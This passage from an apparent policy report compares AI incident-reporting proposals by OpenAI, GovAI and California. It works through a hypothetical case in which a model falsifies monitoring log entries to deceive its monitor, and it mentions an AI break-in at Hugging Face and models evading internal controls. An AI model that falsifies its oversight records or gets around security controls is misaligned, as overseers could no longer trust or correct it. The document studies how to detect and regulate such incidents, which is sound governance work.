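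### Three proposals and where they conflict

GovAI, California's government and OpenAI have all called for changes since the Hugging Face break-in:

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | GovAI, September 2026 | California's recommendations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of concern | Possible breaches of another company's security during training or evaluation | Near misses, and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | A wider range than SB 53 covers |
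| Main duties | Monitor models and strengthen internal security | Report, preserve data and plan repairs | Meet state standards and prepare to shut models down |
| Outside scrutiny | Not part of this request | Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Protection for candid reports | None proposed | Pilot safe harbors | None in the governor's announcement |
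| Would it cover the invented incident? | Probably not | Yes | Probably |

OpenAI's request is the narrowest. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but not the invented incident, in which the model never touched another company's systems. OpenAI also asked for stronger safeguards against models getting around internal controls, which might have prevented the invented incident but wouldn't have brought it to the state's attention.

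The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI made its request. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if California did not change the law. It has also backed state bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

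GovAI's list comes closest to a complete reporting system. It also recommends more reliable attribution, so that an AI agent's actions can be traced to whoever is running it. Hugging Face stopped its intruder before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests, and a victim can't tell the state whom to question without knowing who operates the agent. GovAI's brief is in some tension with the 2025 California report, which favored a narrow start. A short list of named near misses would meet most of the aims of both.

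California's recommendations emphasize preventing incidents more than learning from them. Newsom's September order asked agencies how to require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

That power conflicts with GovAI's hope for early, candid reports. Switching off a leading model for a week could cost its developer far more than the $1 million maximum fine, and a company would weigh that before describing a borderline incident. The state should still be able to stop a model that is about to kill people. But lawmakers could give the decision to officials outside the intake office and limit shutdowns to continuing dangers, so that a company wouldn't risk one by reporting a problem it had already fixed.

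Cal OES could choose incident inspectors from the lists kept under two new California laws, if lawmakers gave the inspectors a right of entry. SB 813 covers independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 covers a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor has told agencies to speed up implementation of both laws.

Proposals also differ on which government should decide. OpenAI hopes compatible state laws will become a national standard. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal law could keep reports out of every court, which no state law can do. But if it also replaced state laws with weaker requirements, the protected reports would contain less information. Becerra has pledged to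 move quickly on California legislation in January.

### The invented report under a redesigned system

Suppose all three states had adopted these changes before March 2027, along with a shared technical team and a single intake office.

The engineer still finds the false log entries on Monday, March 1. On Wednesday, when the safety team concludes that the model deceived the monitor, the company has to preserve the log, the model version, the transcripts and the servers' own connection records. By Saturday it files one notice instead of four. In the notice, the company names the model, picks "falsified monitoring record" from a standard list of failures, and rates how serious the incident could have been. It also says whether other developers might have the same weakness and includes a hash of the evidence.

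On Monday, March 8, a specialist calls the company and asks whether the model could write to the log. The company says yes. On Wednesday the agency sends that question, along with nine others, to all the large developers and gives them two weeks to reply. In the real system, the state might not learn that the log was editable until April, and the other developers might never hear of it.

Two inspectors visit the company the following week. They check the evidence against the hash and compare the log with the connection records, which the model couldn't access. The company's engineers then run the same model 3,000 times while the inspectors watch, and it falsifies the log four times. That suggests a rate of about one run in 750, though with only four cases the true rate could easily be half or double that. The inspectors take no transcripts away. In mid-April they give the intake office three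 pages on what failed, how the company fixed it and what remains uncertain.

Two other developers reply that their monitors have the same weakness. The team asks each for proof of the repair and receives the last one in June. In September the intake office publishes the lesson that a monitor should read records the model can't change. The lesson doesn't name a company or give a date or number of cases, and by then none of the developers that replied still has the flaw.

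The Attorney General can't fine the company for breaking its framework, because the company reported on time and nobody found signs of concealment or recklessness. If the inspectors had found the engineer's ignored warning from December, they would have referred the case.

The patient who sues in 2028 can't use the notice or the inspectors' findings, but the patient's lawyer can still obtain the engineers' testimony and the transcripts and connection records that the company had to keep. Working out what happened from this evidence is harder than reading a report that explains it, and some plaintiffs won't be able to afford an expert who can do it.

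The system would still fail if the company never reported the incident, because inspectors can help only after someone tells the state where to look. A yearly audit of the company's internal incident list would make hiding an incident riskier. The system also depends on other developers replying honestly about their own weaknesses within the two-week deadline, so their replies would need the same protection as a report.

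### What agencies could do without new laws

Several of these changes don't need a legislature:

| Change | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed form | Optional questions now; a law to make them compulsory | Probably by rule | Optional questions now; a law to make them compulsory |
| General warnings in the agency's own words | Procedure | Procedure | Procedure |
| Deletion schedule | Procedure, within state records rules | Procedure, within state records rules | Procedure, within state records rules |
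| Compulsory evidence preservation and inspections | Law | Possibly by rule | Law |
| Limits on forwarding reports to the Attorney General | Agency policy | Agency policy | Law |
| Sharing incident reports with a team from several states | Law | Agreement | Law |
| Compulsory reporting of near misses | Law | Probably a law | Law |
| Protection from discovery and limits on penalties | Law | Law | Law |

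Cal OES could start by asking on its web form for the model's name, the type of failure and whether other models might share it. This would take almost no effort to add, and a company that wanted to help could answer in a few minutes. The agency could also announce that it won't normally send voluntary amendments to the Attorney General. This would reassure companies less than a law would, because the agency could reverse the policy and the Attorney General could demand a report anyway.

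DIGIT's rulemaking power gives it the most room to act. Besides requiring updates and answers to questions, it might be able to make developers preserve evidence. A rule that forced developers to let inspectors in would be more open to challenge in court, since the RAISE Act doesn't mention inspections.

In Illinois, the agency's annual report must include anonymized incident data and any other information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agency could use the second requirement to publish technical lessons without describing the incidents behind them. The first report isn't due until January 1, 2029, but the law doesn't stop the agency from publishing a warning sooner.

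Lawmakers would need to order the other changes carefully. If they required detailed reports before protecting them, state offices would hold transcripts that plaintiffs could subpoena and hackers could steal. Companies would benefit from filing the same four items if the law protected reports without requiring any evidence. California's planned expansion of incident reporting could run into the first problem if the January bills widen the definition and leave the rest of SB 53 as it is.
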